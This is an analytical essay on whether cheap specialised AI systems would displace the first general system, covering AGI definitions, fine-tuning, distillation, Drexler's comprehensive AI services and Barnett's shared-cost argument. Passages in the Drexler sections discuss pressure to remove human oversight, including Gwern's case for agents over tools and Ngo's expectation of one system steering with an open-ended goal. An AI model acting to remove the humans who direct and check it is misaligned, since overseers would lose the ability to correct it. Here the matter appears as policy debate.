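# Specialised AI after the first general system: how fast it spreads and how fast the economy changes

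## What general and specialised systems are, and how one produces the other

A general artificial intelligence (AI) system can do most kinds of cognitive work, meaning work that needs no physical labour, without being rebuilt for each new task. Developers build or adapt a specialised system to do one task, or a narrow family of tasks, well and cheaply. Software that only transcribes speech is specialised, while a system that can transcribe a meeting, spot a legal problem in it and draft a contract that avoids the problem is closer to general. Researchers and companies usually call a fully general system artificial general intelligence (AGI).

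The first general system may be expensive to run, in which case its users would want something cheaper for any task they repeat thousands of times. If single-task systems follow within months, automation could reach the economy as many separate products from many firms, and the general system would be left for work that needs its breadth. If single-task systems take years, or if the general system itself becomes cheap first, a few firms could supply most automated cognitive work, and many occupations could change at about the same time.

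### Generality comes in degrees

*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems separately on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. Stockfish outperforms every human at chess but does nothing else, so it counts as superhuman and narrow. The chatbots of 2023 were general, but at most tasks they were about as good as an unskilled person or a little better. "Competent AGI", the level closest to the plain meaning of a general system, requires performance at or above the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks.

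The scale has only two categories for breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that forecasting a system's effects requires knowing how general it is, and they propose levels from G.0 (no task at all) to G.5 (every human cognitive task). They place AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, at G.1 and a Waymo self-driving car, which handles the full range of driving tasks, at G.2. The language models ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are at G.3 because they work across several domains. A system that could do "most kinds of cognitive work" would be at G.4.

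Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, doubt that the word "general" fits anything, including people. They argue that humans are good at what evolution required of them and poor at much else. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, loses to programs that are not especially hard to write. This is a problem for definitions that require competence at every computable problem, but much less so for a definition that requires only most of the cognitive work people do, which is a long but finite list. Their point that some definitions concern what a system can do immediately, and others what it can learn to do, is harder to dismiss. A model that fails at bookkeeping today but masters it after a day of further training is general under the second kind of definition but not the first.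 Such training is also one of the main ways to make a specialised system.

### Whether anyone could name the first one

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) notes that AI met some older definitions of AGI several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

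Better measurement has not settled whether AI systems are general, partly because their abilities are so uneven. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores ten abilities at ten points each. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. One could judge GPT-5 nearly general or clearly not general, depending on how much weight one gives to its memory score.

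Whether a system counts as general also depends on how reliable it must be. According to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, Astra can work alone on tasks of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only on tasks of about 70 minutes at 80%. It is also unclear what counts as part of the system. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI agent must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing the whole system, including its tools. They acknowledge that this is awkward, because it resembles concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

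Burnell and colleagues nonetheless call AGI a "critical milestone". Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) disagree in *AGI is not a milestone*. They compare AGI with the first nuclear weapon, whose explosion made the project's success obvious and had immediate effects on the world. They expect neither from AGI. If AGI is defined by its economic impact, nobody can check whether it has arrived until the technology has already spread. Definitions based on inner workings are hard to apply because those workings are hard to observe, and benchmark definitions favour systems that pass tests without being much use. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI might begin runaway self-improvement, with abrupt effects, but add that definitions of AGI do not track that ability.

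Part of this dispute arises because AI reaching a threshold of cognitive ability and the economy changing are two different events. Hendrycks and colleagues set a 100% mark that looks more like an endpoint than most, but they state that their score does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and households into everyday production. Someone can accept a threshold for cognition and still deny that the economy will change on a particular date. The remaining disagreement, over how quickly capability leads to economic change, is a factual one. The question about specialised systems also does not require agreement on which general system came first. For each task, we can ask when a general system first did it acceptably and when something cheaper first matched that performance.

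### Broad knowledge in a narrow job

A model with broad knowledge can do a narrow job, much as a person with a law degree can spend every day checking one kind of form. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) describes two narrow tools built on broad language models. One, at the bank Morgan Stanley, turns a client meeting into a summary, a draft email and updated records. The other, the customer-service bot of the payments company Klarna, handled 2.3 million chats in one month of 2024, the workload of 700 human agents.

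A market full of single-purpose AI products is weak evidence that specialised models are replacing general ones, because a single-purpose product can run on a general model. If Klarna replaced the general model behind its bot with a small, specialised one trained on customer-service chats, customers might never notice. A general system can also use a specialised one. Kapoor and Narayanan imagine a general agent that plays chess badly by itself but can use the internet. When asked for a game, it downloads a chess engine and plays at a superhuman level.

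### Routes from a general model to a specialised system

How much a specialised system saves depends on its fixed and running costs. The fixed costs of training, collecting data, testing and connecting the system to a firm's software arise once, however much anyone uses the system. Running costs arise with every use and, for a trained model, are mainly the cost of computation, called inference cost. If the fixed cost is *F*, the running cost per task is *c* and the system does *n* tasks over its life, the average cost per task is *F*/*n* + *c*. Specialising usually means paying a higher *F* to get a lower *c*, so whether it saves money depends on the number of tasks.

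Developers can train a specialised system from scratch. The financial data company Bloomberg did roughly that with BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that learned mainly from financial text. Hasan and colleagues report that BloombergGPT beat the general-purpose GPT-3 on financial tasks, but that GPT-4, a later general model, then beat BloombergGPT on such tasks. Developers can instead start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, and spread its fixed cost across many tasks.

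The lightest way to specialise a general model is to leave the model itself unchanged. A developer writes instructions, connects the model to documents and tools, and limits what it may do. The developer needs knowledge of the job and paid access to the model, but does not need to train it or have access to its parameters. This saves almost all the fixed cost of building a model. It does not lower the running cost, because the full model still handles every request, and long instructions can raise it. The setup cost is not always small either. Morgan Stanley's tool looks simple to its users, but it depends on regulated data pipelines, searchable document stores and a group of people who oversee it.

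In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further on examples of the task, adjusting all of its parameters or only a small part of them. The developer needs good examples, and either access to the parameters or a provider willing to run the training on its own machines. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than training the original model. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard rule that training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens, that comes to about 1.26 million hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Fine-tuning a model of that size with three passes through 10 billion tokens takes about 1,050 hours.

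Fine-tuning does not change what a model costs to run, so a developer saves on running costs only by starting from a small model. Small models have less ability to build on, and Wani and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning can give them broad reasoning skills they lack. Developers also use this kind of refinement to improve general models. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report, attributes a growing part of recent progress to refining models for specific tasks after their initial training.

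Distillation improves a small "student" model by training it on the answers of a large "teacher" model, which often include the teacher's written reasoning. In the simplest version the developer needs only the teacher's text, not its parameters, so a company can distil a rival's model unless the rival restricts access or forbids it. The teacher uses about 2 × *N* × *D* operations to write the text and the student uses about 6 × *N* × *D* to learn from it, where *N* is the parameter count of the model concerned and *D* is the number of tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter student and 800,000 samples from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, Wani and colleagues get about 622 chip-hours, which they present as less than 1/2,000 of the compute needed to train such a model from scratch.

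That comparison favours distillation because the 622 hours cover only the last step. They exclude the original training of the teacher and of the student, which began as a version of Qwen3-8B. Even so, distillation can greatly improve a small model's scores. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 30.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions and 10% on a mathematics competition. A version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 49% and 50.4%, ahead of an ordinary Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which scored 46.7% and 22.5%. Running a model takes roughly 2 × *N* operations per token, so the small model needs about a ninth of the computation for each token. The saving per answer is smaller because models that reason at length write more. Both tests also measure the kind of reasoning that filled most of the teacher's samples, so the scores are little evidence of how much of the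 teacher's broader ability the distilled model kept.

Compression makes an existing model cheaper to run but adds no new abilities. Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits, and pruning removes parameters that contribute little. At 16 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model fills about 16 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits it fills about 4 gigabytes, which many laptops can hold. The developer needs the model's parameters, modest compute and enough test examples to find where performance has dropped. Compression is easier when the model has a narrow job, because losses on other tasks do not matter.

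Finally, a general system can build a specialised one by collecting or generating the data, writing the training code, testing the result and trying again. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) treats AI research and development as one more service that AI systems can provide. The new system can be very different from the general one, such as an ordinary program for sorting invoices that contains no trained model. This method still requires data, compute and, most importantly, a reliable test of success. Without that test, a general system could produce bad specialised systems as readily as good ones. The method saves skilled labour, a fixed cost that can make small tasks not worth automating. Developers can combine it with any of the other techniques.

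### Three delays and four views

Three delays begin when a general system first does a task: the time until other developers match the capability, the time until it is cheap, and the time until firms use it in their work. The first is called the capability lag. Researchers measure it as the time until the task can be done by a rival's model, by an open-weight model that anyone can download, or by a model that runs on cheap hardware.

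These waits can differ enormously in length. Kapoor and Narayanan put Chinese developers at most 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones in 2025, yet they expect the economic effects of AI to take decades, as those of electricity and computing did. Newman (2023) illustrates the wait for lower costs in *When We Forecast AGI*. A human-level system would be a laboratory curiosity at $1,000 an hour but would transform the economy at $1 an hour. If better chips and algorithms together cut the cost tenfold every two years, it would fall from $1,000 to $1 in six years. The rate was a guess from 2023 trends, and measured price declines are a better guide, but the example shows that a capability can exist for years before most employers would consider buying it. The waits also don't have to follow one another in order. A developer can make its own system cheap before any rival catches up,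 and a law firm or a drug company may be willing to pay $1,000 an hour for the right task.

Most disagreement about what follows the first general system is about these delays. Those who share Drexler's picture of an economy of many task-focused AI services expect specialised systems to displace the general one from most work. Others think a single general system would quickly make it possible to automate nearly all tasks. A more worrying forecast is that the first builder keeps its lead, and perhaps widens it until nobody can catch up. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that institutions determine the pace, whichever kind of system is cheaper or more capable.

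## The view that specialised systems displace the first general one

The first general system might be able to do most cognitive work and still do very little of it, because customers could buy something narrower and cheaper for each job. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, gave the fullest version of this view in a 2019 report, which proposes "comprehensive AI services" in place of a single general agent. Rohin Shah's 2019 summary of the report defines a service as an AI system that performs a limited task within set limits on time and resources. Translating a book would be one example. "Comprehensive" corresponds to "general" in AGI. One of the services is developing new services, so the collection could in time take on any task, although no single service could.

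Drexler expects specialised AI services to cover nearly every task before anyone builds a single agent that can do them all. The agent would then enter a market that already had what it offered. His argument also applies if the general system comes first, as long as AI can do much of the work to develop specialised systems and they follow quickly.

### Services instead of an agent

People value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single job needs every ability that AI could have. But customers as a group need a way to get new abilities when new jobs come up. One way would be an agent that teaches itself each new job. Drexler's alternative is to have some systems develop services and others perform them. AI developers already work roughly like this. They choose components and a training method, train on data for the task, measure the results and revise.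 As AI takes over more of these steps, people's role shrinks towards describing what they want and judging the results.

Drexler argues that a general agent able to improve itself would have to be good at AI development before it became good at everything else. Developers close to building one would therefore already have a system that could produce other AI systems, and they could use it at once to make whatever their customers were asking for. Drexler sees no compelling reason to build that system into an agent. He still thinks someone will probably build such an agent unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to.

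Drexler also argues that cost favours specialised systems. Abilities that a system does not need for its job take up computation, so developers who care about cost will leave them out. His example is that an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path.

Drexler also considers end-to-end training, in which developers adjust a whole system at once to improve its final result, instead of building and testing its parts separately. By 2019 this had produced startling results in games and simulated movement. He doubts that it would work well for a system that must both drive and make witty conversation, since it is hard to say what the inputs, outputs and measure of success should be. Training on one job can also miss things that matter to that job. Children often chase balls in playgrounds but rarely across roads, so a self-driving car would benefit from a separate model of human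 behaviour trained on many settings.

The alternative Drexler argues against in these chapters is a self-modifying agent that pursues its own goals in the world. A general model that handles one request at a time is not such an agent, and each of its answers could count as a service under the definition above. So one can accept that self-modifying agents have little commercial value and still expect a general model to do most of the work.

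### The size of firms and the size of AI systems

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) connects Drexler's proposal to an older question in economics. Hanson calls something lumpy if it comes in a few large pieces instead of many small ones. He had argued before that innovation is rarely lumpy, so one small project is unlikely to suddenly improve itself past the rest of the world. He reads Drexler as making a similar claim about tasks, which are lumpy if one system can do a large set of them much more efficiently than many systems that split the set.

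Economists ask the same question about firms. Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to take over each industry and the monopolists to merge. Hanson writes that most scholars today do not think unregulated firms would become huge, and research on "make versus buy" gives part of the reason. A firm does better to make something itself when the work needs tight coordination with its central decisions, or when a useful contract with an outsider would be hard to write. A carmaker might design its own engines because they need that coordination, but buy its light bulbs because neither reason applies. Without such reasons, "smaller tends to be more efficient". Hanson thinks people who expect one unified AI are repeating Marx and Engels's mistake. He thinks they are also making a beginner's programming mistake by overestimating how easy it is to build large software with little internal structure.

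The analogy is flawed because a firm's size is not the same as an AI system's breadth. One company could sell a hundred specialised systems, and one general model could serve thousands of small companies. Limits on how large firms grow therefore provide little direct evidence about how broad a model should be.

People also specialise partly because each person has to spend years learning a profession such as law or medicine, a reason that hardly applies to software. Drexler himself points out that developers can copy what a trained system has learned for the cost of a download, and can spread the cost of training over every copy. A developer who wants a system to know both law and medicine therefore pays for the training once. Developers can still apply the make-or-buy test from firms, combining tasks that need close coordination and separating those that a simple interface can connect.

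### Limited capacity

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the limits of machine learning favour using different specialised systems for different tasks. A model's capacity and its developers' computing power are finite, and a developer who cares about only one task can devote all of both to it. Training on several tasks can also cause negative transfer, in which a change to a model's parameters improves performance on one task but worsens it on another. The paper's main example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, which made dramatic gains in predicting protein structure with an architecture and training designed for that problem.

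Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialisation is compatible with the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which might be raised as an objection to it. The lesson is that methods which make good use of growing computing power tend to beat methods based on human knowledge of the subject. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this but distinguish knowledge of a domain from focus on it. In their view, as computing power grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their structure, but the system will still be better if it is built for proteins.

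The paper's mathematical support is weaker than its practical examples. It relies on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning algorithm is best for every possible problem. But the jobs people pay for are a tiny fraction of all possible problems and are related to each other, so one method could do well on nearly all of them while doing badly on problems that nobody needs to solve.

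Negative transfer is real, but Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with a shared structure can improve one another. How often tasks help one another and how often they interfere has to be found by experiment. The authors also accept an important exception, that a broad system could match the protein specialist if it recovered specialisation internally. Some large models already send each piece of input to a subset of their parameters, so different parts handle different material. The authors count these models as evidence for specialisation, but to a customer such a model is one system that does many things, and it would qualify as general if it did enough of them. The argument from capacity therefore supports specialised parts more strongly than specialised products.

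Repetto (2022), in *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, states the view more bluntly, betting that 1,000 narrow networks would outperform one AGI at a real business or military objective, given equal data, computing power and memory. Repetto argues that the AGI would need more training and more checks, and would answer more slowly, but offers no experiment to support the bet.

### The argument as four premises

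The case for displacement needs something like the following:

1. Customers want tasks done and place little value on generality itself.
2. A specialised system does any given task better than a general one, or equally well for less.
3. Most broad jobs divide into narrow tasks, and coordinating the parts costs less than specialisation saves.
4. When a new task comes up, developers can make a specialised system for it quickly and cheaply.

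If all four premises are true, little work remains for the general system. If one fails for some kinds of work, the general system keeps that work. Specialised systems could therefore easily take over a significant share of the work without fully displacing the general one.

### What customers want

*Is there a sound argument for generality in AI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a "subtraction test" for the first premise. The test is whether we would lose anything of value if we had every specific capability that AGI promises, but in separate narrow models.

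We might have lost some convenience. *Does generality pay?* (2020) compares GPT-3, an early general language model, with a specialised translation program. A GPT-3 user could ask for a French translation in ordinary English, whereas a programmer using specialised services had to learn each service's commands. Users could also describe a task for which nobody had trained a narrow system, and give GPT-3 a few examples.

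Drexler can answer the point about commands, since his scheme includes a service that offers a single interface to all the others. A customer would make a request in ordinary language and never learn which system carried it out. The first premise therefore holds up fairly well, because convenience is a reason to have a general interface, but the systems behind it can be as narrow as their tasks allow. Tasks that nobody anticipated are a harder problem, which mostly concerns how quickly developers can produce new specialised systems.

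### Better at one task

Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks the history of deep learning is evidence against Drexler's view. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end overtook systems that people had divided into parts, and in 2019 the same seemed to be happening in robotics. Shah agrees that services will come first, because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and need less computation. But once someone can build a single integrated agent, he expects it to outperform the services at most tasks.

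This evidence is about how a system is organised, not how many tasks it does. A program can learn end to end and still do only one task, such as finding tumours in scans. Shah drew much the same distinction after exchanging emails with Drexler. He still expected well-integrated systems gradually to replace modular ones, given enough computing power, data and model capacity, but he thought it reasonable to predict that each would be specialised for a particular bounded task. Specialised systems would then still do most of the work, but they would be opaque, which would disappoint Drexler because he wants to be able to inspect the connections between components.

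Language models fit the second premise less well, because the same model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler (2023) acknowledges that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, and that a single general technology now provides many different ones. He had also argued that packing broad abilities into one agent would make it harder to build. Language models, he writes, undercut that argument "significantly (but not decisively)". Barnett's *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) attributes the problem to the original report's neglect of foundation models. BloombergGPT, a financial model, beat GPT-3 at financial tasks and then lost to GPT-4, a small example of how general models can overtake a specialised one as they improve.

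Drexler replies that developers still specialise these models, through further training or through instructions, and that this improves performance, lowers costs and makes behaviour more reliable. As he puts it, "Generality facilitates specialization". This substantially changes the 2019 version of the theory, in which a developer would leave out unneeded abilities from the start because they cost too much. In the 2023 version, broad training is often the best way to acquire the narrow ability, and the developer narrows the system afterwards.

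The second premise therefore looks weak as a claim about training but more plausible about running costs. A translation model may need to learn a lot about the world to translate well, but it probably does not need all of that knowledge for every sentence. How much of it a developer can remove before quality falls will vary by task.

### Jobs that do not divide

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019), another AI safety researcher, argues against the idea that broad jobs can be divided into narrow ones. His example is writing the post itself. For most of that time, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed through conversations and reading and kept updating as he wrote. He also drew on a wide range of background knowledge. He does not see how several services could share the job of understanding an idea, or how one service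 that understood it would pass that understanding to another that wrote essays.

Ngo allows that an advanced system may have parts, but he objects to parts whose roles and connections humans must specify, or at least be able to understand. People do not know the best internal organisation for thinking, so he expects systems that learn their own organisation to win. Drexler's scheme needs each service to have a known task.

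Even when a job can be divided, the parts may have a lot in common. Reading a contract and reading a medical history both require language, common sense and some idea of what people want. Ngo observes that humans use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks, and that if many services need similar faculties, merging them would probably be more efficient. Economists would call this an economy of scope, meaning that two products cost less to make together than apart. Ngo adds that a merged system that picked up new tasks as rapidly as people do would not need retraining for each one, and would then be hard to describe as a service.

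Peter McCluskey, whose review Hanson quotes, raises a milder version of the worry. He argues that modularity normally makes software easier to develop but seems to matter less in machine learning. Hanson replies that even the best machine learning systems have a lot of structure, and that systems of much larger scope will need a lot more. Hanson may well be right, but Ngo could accept this, because a system can have a lot of internal structure and still be one product that does most tasks.

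In the emails that Shah published, Drexler replies that unified agents seem more flexible and efficient only because we imagine them as a closed box, and that whatever is inside the box has to do the same work that the services would do. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that unifying a system removes the work. It is a weaker answer to Ngo's point about shared faculties, because parts that share what they have learned can need fewer resources than parts that each learn it separately.

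A commenter on Shah's summary describes a middle arrangement, in which one language service could supply a keyboard's auto-correction, a translator and several text classifiers. Each of these would send information about its errors back to the language service, which would use it to improve the representation of language they all share. The services would remain separate products, but parts of the network would train together. Shah broadly agrees that such cases lie on a spectrum, and says the main drawback would be that humans would find it harder to read what passes between the services.

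In a comment on *Does generality pay?*, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who has argued both sides of this question, gives a more ordinary reason for not dividing work among specialists. Three people cooking a meal have to spend some effort deciding who does what and tracking one another's progress, and sometimes that effort outweighs the benefit of specialisation. The effort can also grow quickly as specialists are added. Three specialists form three pairs that might need to exchange information, and ten form 45. A coordinator can reduce the 45 connections to ten, but has to understand something about all ten jobs.

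### Replacing the coordinator

In Drexler's scheme, people do much of the highest-level coordination with help from AI. McCluskey tested this on the task of curing cancer. Drexler would want humans to break the goal into narrower ones so they could check that each was compatible with human welfare. McCluskey thought this would delay a cure by hours or perhaps months, compared with an agent that pursued the goal directly. He had not found a realistic case in which the delay would create a strong incentive to use such an agent, but he thought cancer was "close enough to be unsettling".

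Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that the incentive to replace the people still involved in a job grows as AI improves. The argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If people account for a fraction *h* of the time a job takes, speeding up the rest can make the whole job at most 1/*h* times faster. Suppose a job takes ten hours, including one hour that a manager spends dividing up and checking the work. Replacing the manager would save at most 10% of the time. If AI cuts the other nine hours to nine minutes, the job takes 69 minutes, and replacing the manager could save up to 87% of that. Gwern also gives the example of high-frequency trading, where firms compete on speed. If a human caused half the delay in each decision, the firm could at most double its speed by improving everything else.

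People can also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", players compete with the help of chess programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later they mainly picked among moves that the programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human errors increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The humans' remaining role was largely to prepare openings.

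But Gwern is comparing agents, which act by themselves, with tools, which give information to a person who then acts. An agent can be very narrow. The chess programs that made their human partners unnecessary could still only play chess, and a trading algorithm only has to trade. Gwern's argument supports a general system only if we add that the coordinator's job is itself broad.

Ngo argues that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who cannot improve on one AI system's strategic advice or on how another carries it out. He expects the narrow systems to consolidate into one that makes the decisions, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Combining many services to do unfamiliar jobs would also take a broad understanding of the world, so it is hard to build a narrow system that can oversee them.

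Drexler replies that human guidance need not slow things down much. Basic AI research can run quickly with little human involvement because its results do not act on the world directly, and in applications, finding out what people want is part of doing the job well. The point about applications is stronger for designing a hospital than for trading shares. Drexler also replies that coordination is itself a service that narrower services could provide. Ngo guessed that Drexler would say this, and said that the real disagreement would then be over how well an overseer made of narrower services could compete with an undivided one.

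By 2023 the two positions had moved closer together. Drexler now expected the most versatile services to interpret human intentions, coordinate other models and become the functional equivalents of well-behaved general agents, though he still thought their architecture would make them easier to direct and monitor. That would leave a general system with a lasting role, in which it received requests, planned the work and handed the pieces to specialists. The specialists could perform most of the operations while the general system made most of the decisions, so which did more of the work would depend on whether one counts tasks, computation or the value of the result.

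### New tasks and scarce data

The argument depends more than it first appears to on its last premise, that developers can produce new specialists quickly and cheaply. Garfinkel first made a case for specialisation on a podcast, which *Does generality pay?* quotes. He noted that AI researchers found it easier to build separate systems that each played one Atari game well than one system that played them all. He also pointed out that cells in larger organisms tend to specialise more, as do workers in more complex economies. In his later comment on the post, he listed forces that favour generality.

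Uncertainty about what will need doing may favour a general system. An office that handles the same form every day knows which specialised system to buy, but a small company whose staff ask for a spreadsheet in the morning and advice on a lease in the afternoon may save money with a general system, even if that system costs more per task. Building a new specialised system takes time, and so do finding the right existing one and switching to it.

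Garfinkel says that defenders of comprehensive services would probably reply that AI-driven development will get very good at producing new systems on demand and coordinating them. He was unsure whether he found this convincing in the long run. The reply has some force for recurring tasks, because a slow start matters little if the new system then runs a million times. It is much weaker for one-off tasks, because the general system could finish the task before a developer had specified and tested a specialised system for it.

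Data may be harder to produce on demand than software. Garfinkel gives the example of a system that writes Shakespearean sonnets. If there were a trillion sonnets to learn from, the most efficient method would be to train on them alone. Shakespeare left far fewer, so it helps to train first on all kinds of English text and then fine-tune on the sonnets. A reader of the post added a similar example from translation, where training on many languages improves results for languages with few examples of their own.

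Some tasks have almost no relevant data. In the discussion below Shah's summary, the researcher Wei Dai gives the example of a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. It would have few past cases to learn from, and lessons from old technologies may not apply to new ones. Dai suspects that a narrow system would miss what was new about the situation. A general reasoner might do better, but it could also replace many of the narrow services.

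Garfinkel points out, however, that scarce data are a reason to train broad systems, but not necessarily to deploy them. A developer could train a general model on all of English, use it to make a small system that writes only sonnets, and sell the small one. Drexler observed in 2019 that extracting a skill from a trained system can be easier than learning it from experience alone. Specialised systems could then take over the routine work while still depending on a general model for their abilities. Whenever the general model improved, the makers of the specialised systems would have to decide whether the gain justified remaking them.

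## The view that one general system opens almost every task to automation

If developers build specialised systems from a general model, someone else has already paid much of the cost of automating each task. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, built his 2023 revision of Drexler's model on this point. In Drexler's model, as Barnett reads it, developers train a separate system from scratch for each task, using as little compute as the task requires. Automation would then spread from the tasks that need the least compute to those that need the most. Barnett thinks training separately might have made sense in 2018, when training budgets were tiny, but not when adequate performance takes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers would instead adapt one foundation model to each task at a small further cost.

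One reader objected that Drexler had always allowed specialised systems to have broad knowledge. Barnett replied that his point was about tasks sharing the cost of automation, not about how much each system knows.

### Paying for generality once

In Barnett's example, automating any one task from scratch costs $1,000 billion, so automating ten costs $10,000 billion. If a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, automating all ten costs $1,009 billion. The first task costs $1,000 billion either way, but with the general model each later task costs $1 billion.

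This also changes which tasks are worth automating. A developer working from scratch would automate only tasks worth more than $1,000 billion, but one who already has the general model would automate any task worth more than $1 billion. For example, a task worth $11 billion is worth far too little to justify its own system, but 100 such tasks are together worth $1,100 billion, which is more than the $1,099 billion it costs to automate them all through a general model.

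Barnett concludes that the economy would go very quickly from almost no automation to almost complete automation. In Hanson's terms, this would be one big lump of innovation, the opposite of what he predicted. This rapid change would require only a general model that is cheap to adapt, not a single agent that outsmarts everyone and takes over the world.

### Costs that come with each task

Barnett made these numbers up to illustrate the argument, and the result depends heavily on the $1 billion. The table keeps the cost of the first task at $1,000 billion but varies how much of it other tasks can share.

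| Cost specific to each task | Shared cost | Cost of ten tasks | Saving compared with ten separate systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $999 billion | $1,009 billion | 90% |
| $100 billion | $900 billion | $1,900 billion | 81% |
| $500 billion | $500 billion | $5,500 billion | 45% |
| $900 billion | $100 billion | $9,100 billion | 9% |

When each new task costs $500 billion, developers are back to choosing tasks one at a time, starting with the most profitable.

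Data, testing, integration and liability could keep the specific cost high. A hospital that tests a system on X-rays learns little about whether the same system can settle insurance claims. Some of these costs recur with each customer. A thousand firms with the same task can share one model, but each has to connect it to its own records and decide who pays when it makes a mistake. Barnett's example counts each task once, so it leaves out these repeated costs. Someone also has to notice that a task is worth automating. A commenter on his post listed three candidates for this role: the general system itself, the company that made it, or other businesses that pay for access. The commenter doubted that one company could develop products for ten thousand different uses.

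Two years later, Barnett himself described adaptation as still laborious. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) discusses reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earns a good score. According to the essay, developers painstakingly fine-tune large models on narrow tasks in specialised environments, and the resulting skills deteriorate rapidly elsewhere. The essay compares this with language models before GPT-3, when a new task typically required fine-tuning on thousands of examples instead of a few examples in the instructions. Its title predicts a similar change for RL.

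Mechanize, the company that published the essay, builds such environments and sells them to AI labs, so it has a commercial interest in their importance. In one of its environments, a model might have to debug an application, and the grade it receives is the training signal. Epoch AI, a research organisation, interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment startups and also describes the creation of tasks and environments as a key bottleneck. The cost is hard to lower because program-generated exercises, though they take less engineering effort than hand-made ones, are less varied and teach the model less (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025, *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*).

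How much this weakens the 2023 argument depends on how well skills transfer. If practice at debugging also makes a model better at auditing accounts, the cost of the debugging environment belongs in the shared $999 billion. If it improves only debugging, developers also have to pay for training in auditing.

General models can already do a wide range of tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of task from across the US economy. Workers with experience of each task judged whether a manager would accept the model's answer without edits, and 60% of answers passed. The rate ranged from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for the written side of installation, maintenance and repair. The sample favours the models because it includes only tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would save at least 10%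 of the time. The results suggest that general models can need little training specific to each task, at least for moderate reliability, but they provide little evidence about integration or liability, since no manager had to use the answers.

### Specialised descendants of a few models

Barnett still expects specialised systems, because general models cost more to run. Barnett expects developers to fine-tune a model for a task, then compress it as far as possible while keeping its performance acceptable. Epoch AI points out, however, that the price of a given level of capability falls quickly.

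The possible savings are large if tasks differ greatly in how much computation they need. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of how AI automation affects the economy, assumes by default that the hardest tasks need a billion times as much computation to run as the easiest. That figure comes from comparing early character-recognition software with the human brain, and could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. *GATE* nonetheless assumes that frontier models do all automated work, and describes this as a simplification that should have little effect on its results. The choice of model could still matter enormously to a firm that only needs to read addresses on envelopes.

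How far to compress a model depends on the job. Barnett gives the examples of running a company and translation, which a model could plausibly do acceptably with far less compute. A translation service handles a huge number of sentences, most of them worth little, so a cheap, adequate model will do. A chief executive makes fewer decisions, but any of them might draw on knowledge of law, engineering or people, and one bad decision can cost more than a year of computation. Barnett thinks this job could benefit from generality far beyond any human's, so it would make no sense to remove some of it to save on running costs, and jobs like this would stay with the general system.

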